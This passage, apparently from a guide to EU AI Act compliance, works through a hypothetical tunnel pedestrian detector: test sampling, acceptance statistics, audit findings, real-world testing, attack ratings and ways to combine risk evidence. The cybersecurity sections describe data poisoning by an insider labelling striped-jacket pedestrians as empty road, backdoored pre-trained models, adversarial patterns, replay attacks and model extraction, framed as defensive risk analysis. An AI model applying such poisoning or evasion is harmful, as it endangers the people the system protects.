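The definition of the application domain must describe the operating context, the technical conditions for the inputs, and a procedure for drawing samples. For the tunnel, the operating context could be two-lane road tunnels with LED lighting, and the technical conditions could be cameras of a given resolution at a given height. The sampling procedure determines what the test result means. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches on metal parts, 80% of which are blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, the system could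 reach 80% accuracy by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. In a sample with equal numbers of each colour, 80% accuracy would mean that it got at least 60% of the red parts right.

The tunnel provider can't randomly sample the people who will walk into the tunnel next year, but it could draw a posture, a place and a level of visibility at random, in the proportions found in incident records, and have an actor stage each combination. The sample would be only as representative as the records. Schweighofer and colleagues accept that a written definition leaves room for interpretation, and rely on how an "average informed user" would understand it, a standard they compare with product liability law. Two laboratories could still interpret "light smoke" differently, so the provider would do better to state a smoke density.

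Nessler and colleagues derive minimum performance requirements from the acceptable risk, which determines the highest failure rate the model may have. Engineers normally work in the other direction, estimating how likely a failure is and then calculating the risk. The tunnel provider's limit of one collision in 50 years allows a miss rate of at most 0.002. Showing with 95% confidence that the detector achieves this miss rate would require testing it on 1,497 randomly drawn crossings without a miss.

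The test samples count as independent only if no information about them reaches the training process, even through the engineers' memories. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject fixed test sets for certification and want testers to draw the samples after training. They also argue that the Act's phrase "sufficiently representative" is meaningless for test data unless the data are randomly sampled from a defined domain. That is a little too strong, since a carefully balanced set of scenarios can be representative in the sense that it covers everything important. A random sample is still needed to support a claim about how often the system will fail.

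Outsiders can't check how strictly TÜV AUSTRIA applies all this because its catalogue is not public, as *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes. The certificate also does not replace a conformity assessment under the Act. Schweighofer and colleagues expect their approach to meet the coming standards, but state that it is not part of any accredited scheme or of a notified body's assessment.

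### An acceptance test with 960 correct answers

Suppose the detector is required to classify at least 95% of short video clips correctly as "person" or "empty road". The tester draws 1,000 clips at random, and the detector gets 960 right. That is 96%, which is above the requirement, but a detector with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would do at least this well about 8% of the time. Testers usually accept at most a 5% chance of such a lucky pass, so the detector fails.

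Another way to see this is to calculate the lowest accuracy that is still compatible with the result. A common approximation for this one-sided 95% lower bound is

0.96 − 1.645 × √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 1,000) = 0.9498,

which is just under 0.95. An exact calculation looks for the accuracy p at which 960 or more correct answers would occur 5% of the time, and gives about 0.948.

With 961 correct answers, the detector passes under the approximation but fails under the exact method, which requires 962. The provider should therefore name the method as well as the threshold in the test plan. Otherwise, it could choose whichever method the detector passes.

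More data would help. If the detector got 1,920 of 2,000 clips right, the measured accuracy would still be 96%, but a detector with a true accuracy of 95% would do this well only about 2% of the time. Schweighofer and colleagues show the same effect with a required accuracy of 90%, where 94 correct answers in 100 are not enough but 188 in 200 are.

Systems that are only slightly better than required often fail the test. A detector with a true accuracy of 96% has about a 41% chance of getting at least 962 of 1,000 answers right. For an 80% chance of passing, the provider would need to test it on roughly 2,800 clips.

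A provider that runs several tests is more likely to pass at least one by luck. If it tests ten versions, each with a true accuracy of 95%, on separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend dividing the permitted 5% by the number of tests, which here leaves 0.5% for each version. They also apply this kind of correction when a system has multiple performance requirements. The correction is needed when the provider can select only the successful results. It is unnecessarily strict when the system must pass every test to get a certificate, because a system that falls short on one requirement already has at most a 5% chance of passing that test.

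### What the auditors found

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from several years of audits. Many concern data leakage, where training or testing includes information that the model should not have. One such mistake is putting frames from the same video sequence in both the training data and the test data.

This is easy to do by accident. If the tunnel provider has 100 clips of 100 frames each and assigns 20% of the frames to the test set at random, practically every clip will have frames in both the training and test sets. The detector can then score well by recognising scenes from its training data. The provider can avoid this by keeping all frames from the same clip, and preferably from the same night of filming, in one set.

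Experienced researchers have made the same mistake. The first version of a well-known study on detecting pneumonia used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and divided the images at random, so some patients appeared in both the training and the validation data. In a later version, the researchers kept each patient's images in the same dataset, and the measured performance fell.

Auditors also found inadequate definitions of the application domain. Some developers had trained and tested a system intended for all of Europe only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Others had ignored how the recording equipment affected the data. Some had imitated difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting real pictures, which is risky because performance in artificial fog is a poor predictor of performance in real fog.

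Neglected bias was another problem. Test data underrepresented some groups, and developers concentrated on cases where the model did what they expected. A random sample doesn't solve this by itself, because it may include only a few wheelchair users. The tunnel provider has to set a separate requirement for them and collect enough cases to test it.

Finally, some developers had no way to notice drift. If the tunnel provider made this mistake, it would keep citing its acceptance test after the new lamps made the result obsolete. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend checking performance as well as changes in the inputs, because some input changes are harmless.

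They do not report how often each mistake occurred, so their list can't show how common these problems are among AI developers. TÜV AUSTRIA also sells audits, so it has an interest in showing that audits find mistakes. The list is still useful to the tunnel provider, because each mistake can make a detector perform better in testing than in use.

### Testing in real-world conditions

*Article 60* of the EU AI Act lets a provider temporarily test a system outside a laboratory or simulation before it goes on sale. This does not count as placing the system on the market, so the provider can run the test before completing a conformity assessment. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, well before the high-risk requirements apply. It originally covered only the uses in Annex III,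 which include the tunnel. The European Parliament and Council extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, and now let Member States set up similar schemes for products under Section B.

The provider must submit a test plan to the national market surveillance authority, which supervises products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.

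Even a full year would be too short to measure the tunnel detector's miss rate, because only about 20 people would be on the carriageway in that time. Six months would usually be enough for the provider to tell a detector that raises 10 false alarms a year from one that raises 40, since the first should produce about five and the second about 20.

Testing in a real tunnel also exposes the system to inputs that nobody thought to simulate, such as a tarpaulin coming loose from a lorry. It shows how often smoke and glare occur and whether control room staff mute the alarm at night. Simulation is still better for rare and dangerous situations, because the provider can repeat a fire a thousand times without hurting anyone.

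Article 60 has several protections for the people involved:

- They must give informed consent, and can withdraw at any time without a reason and have their personal data deleted.
- The provider must give appropriate protection to people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.
- Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's outputs.
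- The provider must report serious incidents and immediately reduce the danger, or else suspend or end the test.

The authority can also inspect the test unannounced, and the provider remains liable for damage under the ordinary rules.

In a tunnel test, an actor can sign a consent form, but a driver whose engine fails can't agree in advance to take part. The article makes an exception where asking for consent would prevent the test, but only for law enforcement. Whether the driver needs to consent depends on whether he "participates" in the test, and the Act's definition of a test subject doesn't make clear whether someone who merely passes a camera participates.

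The outputs are also difficult to reverse. The operator can raise the barriers again after a false alarm, but it can't undo a rear-end collision caused by the red signal. The safest design is to run the detector in shadow mode, with no control over the signals, while the operator keeps its existing safeguards. Data protection law would still apply to the footage.

Shadow mode can't show how drivers react when the signals suddenly turn red. To test this, the provider could close the tunnel to the public and hire drivers who have agreed to take part. But they would know they were in a test, and would probably brake more calmly than someone on the way to work.

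## How do attacks enter the risk assessment?

A year of shadow-mode testing in the tunnel would show how often smoke and glare occur. But if nobody attacked the system during that year, the provider would learn almost nothing about the chance of an attack. The AI Act still requires the provider to assess that risk, and defines risk partly by probability. Security analysts therefore mostly estimate how hard an attack would be instead of how often it happens.

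### Why past attacks are a poor guide

Suppose 40 tunnels have used the same detector for five years, and nobody has attacked any of them by replaying a recording of empty road. If these attacks occurred at random, like lamp failures, 200 tunnel-years without one would support a rate below about one in 67 years per tunnel. But an attacker chooses the tunnel, the night and the worst-protected camera, so the absence of past attacks doesn't justify that estimate.

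Attackers also react to defences. If the provider adds a signed time stamp to every frame, an intruder may stop replaying video and attack the computer that checks the stamps instead. Nolte and colleagues cite this as one reason no provider can guarantee complete protection, even against one known type of attack.

Attackers also share methods. If someone publishes working instructions for the replay, all 40 tunnels become easier to attack on the same day, whereas a failed lamp in one tunnel doesn't make lamps fail elsewhere.

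Deliberate attacks can also defeat redundancy. Even if the cameras and laser scanners fail independently in smoke, an intruder who controls the network carrying their signals can block both at once.

### Rating an attack

Analysts usually rate the access an attacker needs, the effort and knowledge the attack takes, and its impact if it succeeds. The first three together show how feasible the attack is. For the tunnel, the provider might write:

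| Attack | Access | Effort | Knowledge | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay a recording of empty road | The video network | Days | The network's layout | The detector misses everyone on that stretch |
| Wear a printed pattern that hides a person | The carriageway | Weeks to design, minutes to copy | How the model reacts to patterns | The detector misses the wearer |
| Mislabel training pictures | A job at the labelling contractor | Hours | How the provider checks labels | Every tunnel with the update misses certain people |
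| Copy the model by sending it many queries | A customer account | Weeks | Machine learning | No direct harm, but the printed pattern becomes easier to design |

These ratings are judgements, but the provider can check some of them, for example by hiring someone to try to break into the video network and timing how long it takes. A tester who has the network plans will be faster than a stranger, so the provider should record what the tester knew at the start. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft standard from May 2026 on the cybersecurity of AI systems, has a separate clause on assumptions about attackers' knowledge.

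An attack can be feasible but unlikely. Almost anyone could drop a stone from a motorway bridge, for example, but very few people do. The provider therefore has to consider who would gain from an attack. It doesn't need to give a precise probability, because the draft treats "probability" as a synonym for likelihood and lets assessors express it in words or numbers.

### The attacks named in Article 15

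Paragraph 5 of Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It names several problems specific to AI that providers must address where appropriate:

- **Data poisoning:** the attacker manipulates the data used to train the model.
- **Model poisoning:** the attacker manipulates the model itself, or a pre-trained component that the provider builds on. For example, someone could plant hidden behaviour in a free network that the provider downloads.
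- **Adversarial examples and model evasion:** the attacker crafts an input that makes the model err. Adversarial distance measures how small the change can be.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** the attacker extracts information about the model or its training data, such as whether a certain person's picture was in it.
- **Model flaws:** the model has a weakness that someone can exploit.

Nolte and colleagues call "model flaws" a vague legal term. CEN-CENELEC define a flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation. In the tunnel, a flaw could be that the detector shrinks every picture before analysing it, so that a person far from the camera almost disappears.

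Nolte and colleagues suggest deciding whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by imagining that the provider replaces the AI model with fixed rules written by people. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. For example, a pattern designed to confuse a neural network would probably not fool a simple motion sensor. A replayed recording would fool both, so it is an ordinary security problem, although the general duty in paragraph 5 still covers it.

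Nolte and colleagues also read the cybersecurity duty as slightly weaker than the robustness duty. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks, perhaps because providers have less control over attackers. That reasoning is weak for vulnerabilities the provider could easily have removed, such as a default password.

### From a false label to a collision

Suppose thieves want to steal copper cable from the tunnel at night, and need to walk in without turning the signals red. One of them works for the firm that labels the provider's training pictures. After the road operator changes the lamps, the provider sends 20,000 new pictures for labelling. In 200 of them, a person wears a jacket with two diagonal stripes, and this thief labels all 200 "empty road".

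The provider retrains the detector, which learns to ignore people in striped jackets. The detector then passes an acceptance test of 1,497 randomly drawn crossings without a miss, because none of the actors wears that jacket, and the provider sends out the update.

The thieves put on their jackets and walk in. The hazardous situation is that they are on the carriageway while the signals are green. The harm occurs when a lorry hits one of them, or swerves and hits another vehicle. If they make ten trips a year and 1 in 20 ends in a collision, the expected number of collisions is 0.5 a year, which is 25 times the provider's limit.

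A provider who considered only attackers trying to cause a crash would have missed this scenario, because the thieves never meant to hurt anyone. The attack could also harm a road worker who happens to own a similar jacket.

CEN-CENELEC sort security measures into five kinds, and the provider could use one of each here:

| Kind of measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Have two separate firms label each picture |
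| Detect | Check every picture labelled "empty road" in which the old detector finds a person |
| Respond | Return all tunnels to the old version |
| Resolve | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Control | Let laser scanners close the tunnel without the cameras |

The detection measure takes little effort. If the old detector finds the person in 90% of such pictures, its output will contradict about 180 of the 200 false labels.

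### From the 2023 principles to a draft standard

While the Act was still a proposal, the European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) set out guiding principles for the cybersecurity requirement. The requirement applies to the whole system, not directly to the model or other components. The provider must therefore assess the security risks of the system's design and combine established security practice with controls specific to AI throughout the system's life.

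The European Commission also acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to secure AI models fully. A system with a vulnerable model could still comply if other measures reduced the risk enough. For the tunnel, this means the provider need not make the neural network immune to every printed pattern if a thermal camera would still detect the person wearing it. But the Commission thought compliance might be impossible for some systems that used emerging technologies.

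The 2026 draft turns these ideas into a procedure. The provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, and then selects, tests and documents measures. The results feed into the overall risk management process under Article 9. The draft aims to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure works well enough, but it does not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

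The draft covers only AI-specific security and leaves conventional IT security to other standards. A provider who followed only this draft could protect the system against striped jackets but overlook the replayed video, an attack that requires no knowledge of AI.

It also defines cybersecurity risk in terms of loss or disruption from an incident affecting the AI system, whereas the Act defines risk in terms of harm to people. The poisoned detector keeps running normally, so the road operator may notice no disruption until someone is hit. The provider therefore has to trace each attack to the injuries it could cause, as in the example of the thieves.

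### How the Cyber Resilience Act connects

Much of the conventional security work falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. The Act would very probably cover the tunnel detector. The manufacturer must assess cybersecurity risks, use the results at every stage from planning to maintenance, and handle vulnerabilities effectively during a stated support period.

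Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets a provider use this work to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if two conditions are met. The product and the manufacturer's processes must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the provider's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. The provider must therefore still address poisoning and evasion. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act added a provision on this link between the two laws, and the provision has applied since 2 August 2026.

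The provider normally follows the AI Act's conformity assessment procedure for both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. But if the AI Act would let the provider assess its own conformity, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedures apply to the cybersecurity requirements for certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical.

This route doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, which the provider must still demonstrate separately.

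### Calculating ratings from files

Two assessors can rate the same attack differently, and an authority may struggle to find out why. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) propose using fixed rules to calculate an attack's feasibility from files that others can inspect, including lists of software components, security scan results, signatures on released models and the settings of online interfaces.

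An assessor uses the files to score up to 62 security controls from 0 to 3. For limits on requests to an online service, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to traffic. The rules then connect these controls to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems and defences against them. A defence may have mandatory controls and alternatives, and its strength is

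min(weakest mandatory control, strongest alternative).

If the mandatory controls score 3 and 1 and the alternatives score 0 and 2, the defence's strength is min(1, 2) = 1. The program combines the strengths of all the defences against a technique into a feasibility rating from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. If any core defence has strength 0, feasibility is 3 however strong the others are. The system's owner rates impact separately.

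Huang and colleagues used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to prove four properties for every possible combination of scores:

- All results stay on the scale from 0 to 3.
- Every combination of scores produces a rating for every technique.
- The program always returns the highest rating whose conditions hold.
- Strengthening a control never makes an attack more feasible.

The solver ran 302 searches and found no counterexample. The last property means a provider can't worsen its rating by improving its security.

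They then tested the framework on five open-source projects. KServe, vLLM and TorchServe run AI models as online services. Ultralytics is a library for object detectors similar to the one in the tunnel, and the fifth project is a demonstration that classifies cassava leaves. They rated 54 techniques using the 15 controls they could assess from public files, then recalculated the ratings as if up to eight of those controls had the top score.

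| Project | Techniques at feasibility 3, before | After | Techniques at feasibility 0, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 19 | 19 | 2 | 9 |
| vLLM | 25 | 25 | 0 | 9 |
| Ultralytics | 42 | 38 | 0 | 9 |
| TorchServe | 30 | 25 | 0 | 9 |
| Cassava example | 54 | 43 | 0 | 9 |

Many techniques stayed at 3 because they depended on core defences that the eight controls didn't supply. Huang and colleagues also actually added an automatic inventory of software components and an automatic code scan to copies of KServe and vLLM. In each project, one of the 54 techniques moved from 1 to 0.

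### Is a reproducible rating correct?

The program always gives the same ratings for the same scores, but people assign the scores. When a second assessor scored two of the projects, the two assessors agreed on 18 of 30 scores and differed by more than one level only once. Huang and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. However, seven of the 12 disagreements were about whether a control deserved a 0 or a higher score, and a single 0 can give a technique the highest feasibility rating.

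The rules are also a choice. When Huang and colleagues made every control mandatory, all 54 techniques in all five projects got a 3, both before and after the improvements. Those ratings were perfectly reproducible but useless for comparing projects.

A comparison of Ultralytics and vLLM suggests that some of the main ratings are wrong too. Ultralytics scored at least as well as vLLM on all ten controls that the assessor scored for both, yet it had 42 techniques at feasibility 3, while vLLM had 25. The assessor marked the other five controls "not applicable" to Ultralytics, four of them because they concern online interfaces. Stronger controls never increase feasibility, so the program must have treated at least some of these five as weak. Ultralytics is a library that runs inside other people's software and may have no online interface to protect, so part of its poor rating probably comes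 from controls that don't apply to it.

Huang and colleagues did not attack the projects to check whether techniques with high ratings were easier. They present feasibility as a measure of what the observed controls would allow, not as a forecast of attacks. A tunnel provider could test its own ratings by hiring attackers to try techniques with high and low ratings, without telling them which are which. It would also need to look beyond its code, because a repository contains little evidence about who can enter the video network.

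The framework therefore mainly helps an authority find the exact score or rule it disputes and see how changing it affects the result. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but the authority still has to notice them.

### Why a threat rating needs a date

To make results reproducible, Huang and colleagues fixed the version of ATLAS they used. That version dates from November 2025, almost a year before they published the framework, and attackers' tools can change in much less time.

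On 3 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI was helping people find far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A provider who had relied on the first report for a low threat rating would have had to revise it within the month, and the rating may already have been too low when the provider wrote it, because attacks had been rising since September.

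The NCSC found that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. These tools are fast, thorough and cheap to run. They exploit familiar weaknesses, and established security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. In the tunnel provider's table, the effort and knowledge needed for the replay would fall, while the access and impact would stay the same. A forgotten maintenance password that used to be a small risk now needs urgent attention.

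The agency also found that the tools are noisy on a network and easy to detect, but warned that future versions might be stealthier. If the provider relies on detecting intruders, it should record that it is assuming they can be detected and that this may stop being true.

Each rating therefore needs a date, its sources and a date for the next review. A published attack should trigger an earlier review, as should a new flaw in the cameras, an official warning or a new contractor with access to training data. The provider also has to assign someone to watch for these events, or they will not lead to a review.

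### When safety and security conflict

An urgent security patch can invalidate safety tests. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Suppose the tunnel's camera maker releases a patch for a flaw that lets intruders replace the picture, and the patch also changes how the camera compresses video. The provider ran its 1,497 test crossings with the old compression, and repeating them would take about 31 nights of four-hour closures.

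Waiting a month to install the patch leaves the tunnel open to a known attack, but installing it at once may make the detector miss more people, and nobody will know how many. If the provider kept uncompressed footage of the old crossings, a reasonable compromise is to run it through both versions of the compression and compare the detector's results, which might take an afternoon. If the results match, the operator can install the patch, lower the speed limit and have someone watch the screens until the provider has repeated enough real crossings. The provider could also ask the camera maker to release security fixes separately from changes to the picture.

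Other conflicts arise in the design. Closing the tunnel whenever a frame fails its time-stamp check protects anyone who might be on the road. But it would also let an intruder close the tunnel at will by corrupting a few frames, causing rear-end collisions and holding up ambulances. The system could instead lower the speed limit and call the control room when one camera fails the check, and close the tunnel only if a second sensor also fails or detects someone. That would leave a person in front of the first camera less well protected for a few seconds.

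A strict login on the barrier controls keeps intruders out, but it may also delay an operator who needs to close the tunnel during a fire. The provider could let anyone in the control room close the tunnel with a physical button but require a login to reopen it.

Safety information can help attackers too. The road operator needs to know that the detector misses 1 person in 100 when there is smoke, so it can assign staff to watch the screens on smoky nights. A thief could use the same figure to choose when to go in. The provider can't withhold the detailed figures from the people who have to keep the tunnel safe, but it can restrict them to the operator and the authorities.

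## How are the separate results combined into one judgement of risk?

By this stage the tunnel provider has miss rates for two conditions, robustness measurements, a list of passed scenarios and a table of rated attacks. Article 9 requires a judgement on the overall residual risk, but these results are in different units. The provider can multiply some of them together. For the rest, researchers have proposed catalogues of questions, sums of risk terms and structured arguments, but none has become standard. Görge, Haedecke and colleagues (2025), in *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments*, wrote that nobody had yet established a definitive procedure for AI quality assurance, and that people had little practical experience of assessing different systems.

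### From a miss rate to a number of harms

Most of the people the detector misses get off the road unhurt. With the automatic lower speed limit, about a quarter of misses end in a collision. If four in five of those collisions injure or kill someone, the chance of harm after a miss is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. With 20 people a year on the carriageway and the original miss rate of 0.00145, the expected harm is

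20 × 0.00145 × 0.2 = 0.0058 harms a year,

or about one in 170 years. More smoke and glare raised the miss rate to 0.00335, which gives

20 × 0.00335 × 0.2 = 0.0134 harms a year,

or one in 75 years. The provider's limit of one collision in 50 years corresponds to 0.016 harms a year, so the system still meets it. It does so only because of the lower speed limit. Without that measure, half of all misses would end in a collision, and the result would be 0.0268.

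This calculation assumes that a miss is equally dangerous in clear air and in smoke. It probably isn't, because drivers can't see well in smoke either. Suppose the chance of harm after a miss is 0.1 in clear air and 0.245 in smoke or glare. For the original mix of conditions, the total is still 0.0058. For the new mix it is

20 × (0.7 × 0.0005 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.245) = 0.0154,

which is 15% more than the simple product and only just within the limit. The provider should therefore multiply within each condition first and add the results afterwards.

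The provider should report the 0.025 injuries a year from false alarms separately, because adding them to this figure would count a sore neck the same as a death.

### Adding a second sensor

Suppose the provider adds a laser scanner that can close the tunnel by itself. It misses 1 person in 1,000 in clear air and 3 in 100 in smoke or glare, so its average miss rate in the new mix of conditions is 0.0097. Multiplying the two sensors' average miss rates suggests that both miss the same person about 1 time in 31,000. The table shows how much this figure depends on whether their misses coincide.

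| Assumption | Share of people missed | Harms a year | One harm in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras alone | 0.00335 | 0.0134 | 75 years |
| Scanner added, misses independent overall | 0.00003 | 0.00013 | 7,700 years |
| Misses independent within each condition | 0.00009 | 0.00036 | 2,800 years |
| Thick smoke also blinds the scanner in a tenth of the cameras' misses in smoke or glare | 0.00038 | 0.0015 | 660 years |
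| Scanner misses everyone the cameras miss in smoke or glare | 0.0030 | 0.012 | 83 years |

The scanner's miss rates are the same in every row that includes it, but the results differ by a factor of about 90. Multiplying the averages underestimates the combined miss rate because smoke raises both sensors' miss rates at once. Calculating each condition separately only partly corrects for this, because even within "smoke or glare" the worst smoke can blind both sensors.

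It takes a lot of testing to find out which row is right. If the provider runs 299 crossings in smoke and the two sensors never miss the same person, the result supports only a joint miss rate below 0.01, which the cameras already achieve alone. Supporting the 660-year figure would take almost 2,400 such crossings. Until the provider has run them, the cautious choice is the last row, in which the scanner adds very little protection. A radar might be a better second sensor, because smoke hardly affects it.

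The scanner will also add false alarms. Ten more a year would injure more people than the scanner could protect, though most of the injuries would be less severe.

### Why the attack stays out of the sum

When an intruder replays a recording of empty road, the system doesn't lower the speed limit, so the chance of harm to a person on the road goes back up to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The provider could multiply this by an attack rate, but it would have to guess the rate. One attack in 1,000 years would add 0.0004 harms a year to the total and one every five years would add 0.08, so the total would mostly reflect the guess.

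The provider can instead work backwards from its limit. In the new mix, the simple product leaves a margin of 0.016 − 0.0134 = 0.0026 harms a year. One successful replay attack about every 150 years, with one person on the road, would use up that margin. The 40 tunnels have no recorded attacks, but their record is too short to show that attacks are rarer than this. The provider should therefore report the attack on a separate line, with its feasibility rating, the measures against it and a review date. Whoever judges the overall residual risk then has to consider both lines.

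### How researchers have tried to combine the rest

Much of the other evidence, such as the privacy rating or the quality of the instructions, has no probability attached. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ways to analyse AI risks. Some researchers propose independent audits. Others calculate indicators, such as a set for finance that measures sustainability, accuracy, fairness and explainability. A third group adapts scenario methods from climate policy, and a fourth borrows techniques from safety-critical industries, such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds.

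Governments use scores too. Canadian federal bodies must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation before they automate a decision about people, and the answers place the system on one of four levels. A level is easy to act on because it determines how much review the project needs, but it doesn't show what could go wrong.

Irigoyen and colleagues find that researchers often study one kind of risk at a time and have rarely validated their methods in different organisations. The methods below all try to cover several kinds of risk. The catalogues from Fraunhofer and Zurich are closest to an audit, and the sum that Stettinger and colleagues propose is closest to an indicator. Safety cases come from safety engineering.

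### The Fraunhofer catalogue

Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, published its AI Assessment Catalog in German in 2021. The English version, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

The assessor first rates each dimension low, medium or high according to the damage a failure could do, and drops those rated low. Reliability is never rated low, because if errors didn't matter, a program that gave random answers could replace the system. For each remaining dimension, the assessor lists the risks, sets objectives for reducing them, and chooses criteria for judging whether the system has met the objectives.

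The second half of the assessment reverses the order of the first. The developer documents its measures, which can concern the data, the AI component, the surrounding system or its operation. The assessor judges whether these measures meet the criteria in each risk area, summarises the results for each dimension, and then considers all the dimensions together, including conflicts between them.

Reliability alone has five risk areas. In the tunnel, misses in clear air would come under standard cases and misses in smoke under robustness. A lens covered in mud belongs to a third area, for inputs that the model can't be expected to handle and that the system should intercept. The fourth area covers how well the model estimates its own uncertainty, and the fifth, "control of dynamics", covers changes such as the new lamps.

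The catalogue sets no general thresholds, because a limit that suited one application would be too lax or too strict for another. It also has no formula for the overall result. Instead, the assessor writes an argument. A figure such as 0.0134 harms a year would be used in that argument as evidence of whether the system meets a criterion that the provider chose.

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* reports a trial of this procedure on software that recognises emotions in faces. An art installation used the software to change the course of a film according to the viewer's expression. The researchers rated four dimensions medium and examined two of them, reliability and fairness, in detail. They dropped transparency, along with safety and security, because they rated these low. They found that reliability could be certified after better testing and documentation.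 Fairness needed much more work because nobody had defined which groups to compare or how to measure differences between them, and the researchers could not reach a positive result.

Much of the difficulty came from the system the researchers chose. Its developers had moved on to other projects, and the researchers had to fill gaps in the documentation with assumptions. But they also found near-duplicate questions, little guidance on how to answer them, and a focus on documents instead of code. An assessor who reads only documents might never learn that every test crossing in the tunnel took place in good light. Poretschkin and colleagues do allow assessors to run their own tests, and consider the result more reliable when they do.

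### The Zurich framework and its certification scheme

*A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues, 2023), from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), keeps Fraunhofer's six dimensions but moves some of their contents. It puts data quality in a separate part so that assessors don't check the same data again under fairness and reliability. Control of dynamics is also separate, because drift can affect every dimension. That part covers further training during operation and changes outside the model, including new hardware, laws and social values.

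The framework divides inputs into three kinds. Regular cases have minor disturbances, irregular cases have major ones, and error cases are outside the area the system was built for. In the tunnel, these could be clear air, smoke and a lens covered in mud.

A miss rate is a sensible measure for calculating harm in clear air and smoke, but the detector misses everyone when its lens is covered, so the useful measure then is how often the system detects the problem and alerts the control room. If mud covers the lens for one day a year and the system fails to detect it one time in ten, error cases add about 1/365 × 0.1 = 0.00027 to the overall miss rate. That is almost a fifth of the original 0.00145, and none of the test crossings would have revealed it.

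Brunner and colleagues tried the framework on a model that helps dermatologists classify skin lesions, using 25,331 images. They conclude that the trial confirmed the framework's usefulness, but they report neither the model's error rates nor an overall judgement. The trial therefore shows that assessors can choose methods for each objective, but it provides little evidence about whether the resulting judgement would be right.

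A later project turned the framework into a certification scheme. ZHAW worked on it with the certification company CertX from November 2022 to December 2024, according to the university's *certAInty* project page. Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues (2025) describe the scheme in *AI Assessment in Practice*. They analysed 38 standards, laws and guidance documents and derived objectives from them. Each objective has "means of compliance", such as a document the applicant must supply or a test it must run.

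| Aspect | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

The scheme keeps the objectives in Jira, a project management program, and links each one to its means of compliance. A separate software pipeline retrains and tests the model whenever someone changes its code or data. The researchers identified 95 technical methods and selected 50 for testing. They tried the workflow on two systems, one for skin lesions and one for detecting vehicles on construction sites, but don't report which objectives the systems met. They had not yet covered fairness or data privacy.

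The scheme specifies what to test in much more detail than the original catalogue, but it makes less progress on how to combine the results. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues call aggregating risks one of the main obstacles to AI assessment and say that many frameworks lack a widely accepted method for it, but they describe no formula of their own.

### A sum of residual risks

Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, do propose formulas. They start from the system's operational design domain and its "behaviour competencies", meaning what it can do within that domain. They compare these with the target domain, meaning the real conditions in which people will use the system.

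They then define three residual risks, each with one part for the domain and one for the competencies. Boundary risk concerns where the design domain ends, deployment risk concerns conditions that testing did not cover, and current risk concerns the conditions at a given moment. For deployment, the two parts are

domain risk = target domain − design domain

competency risk = target domain ÷ (overlap of target domain and competencies).

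An assessor adds up the risks and compares the total with a threshold to get a yes-or-no answer on whether the risk is acceptable. If the total is too high, the operator can restrict where the system works. If too little overlap remains, the system has to stop safely.

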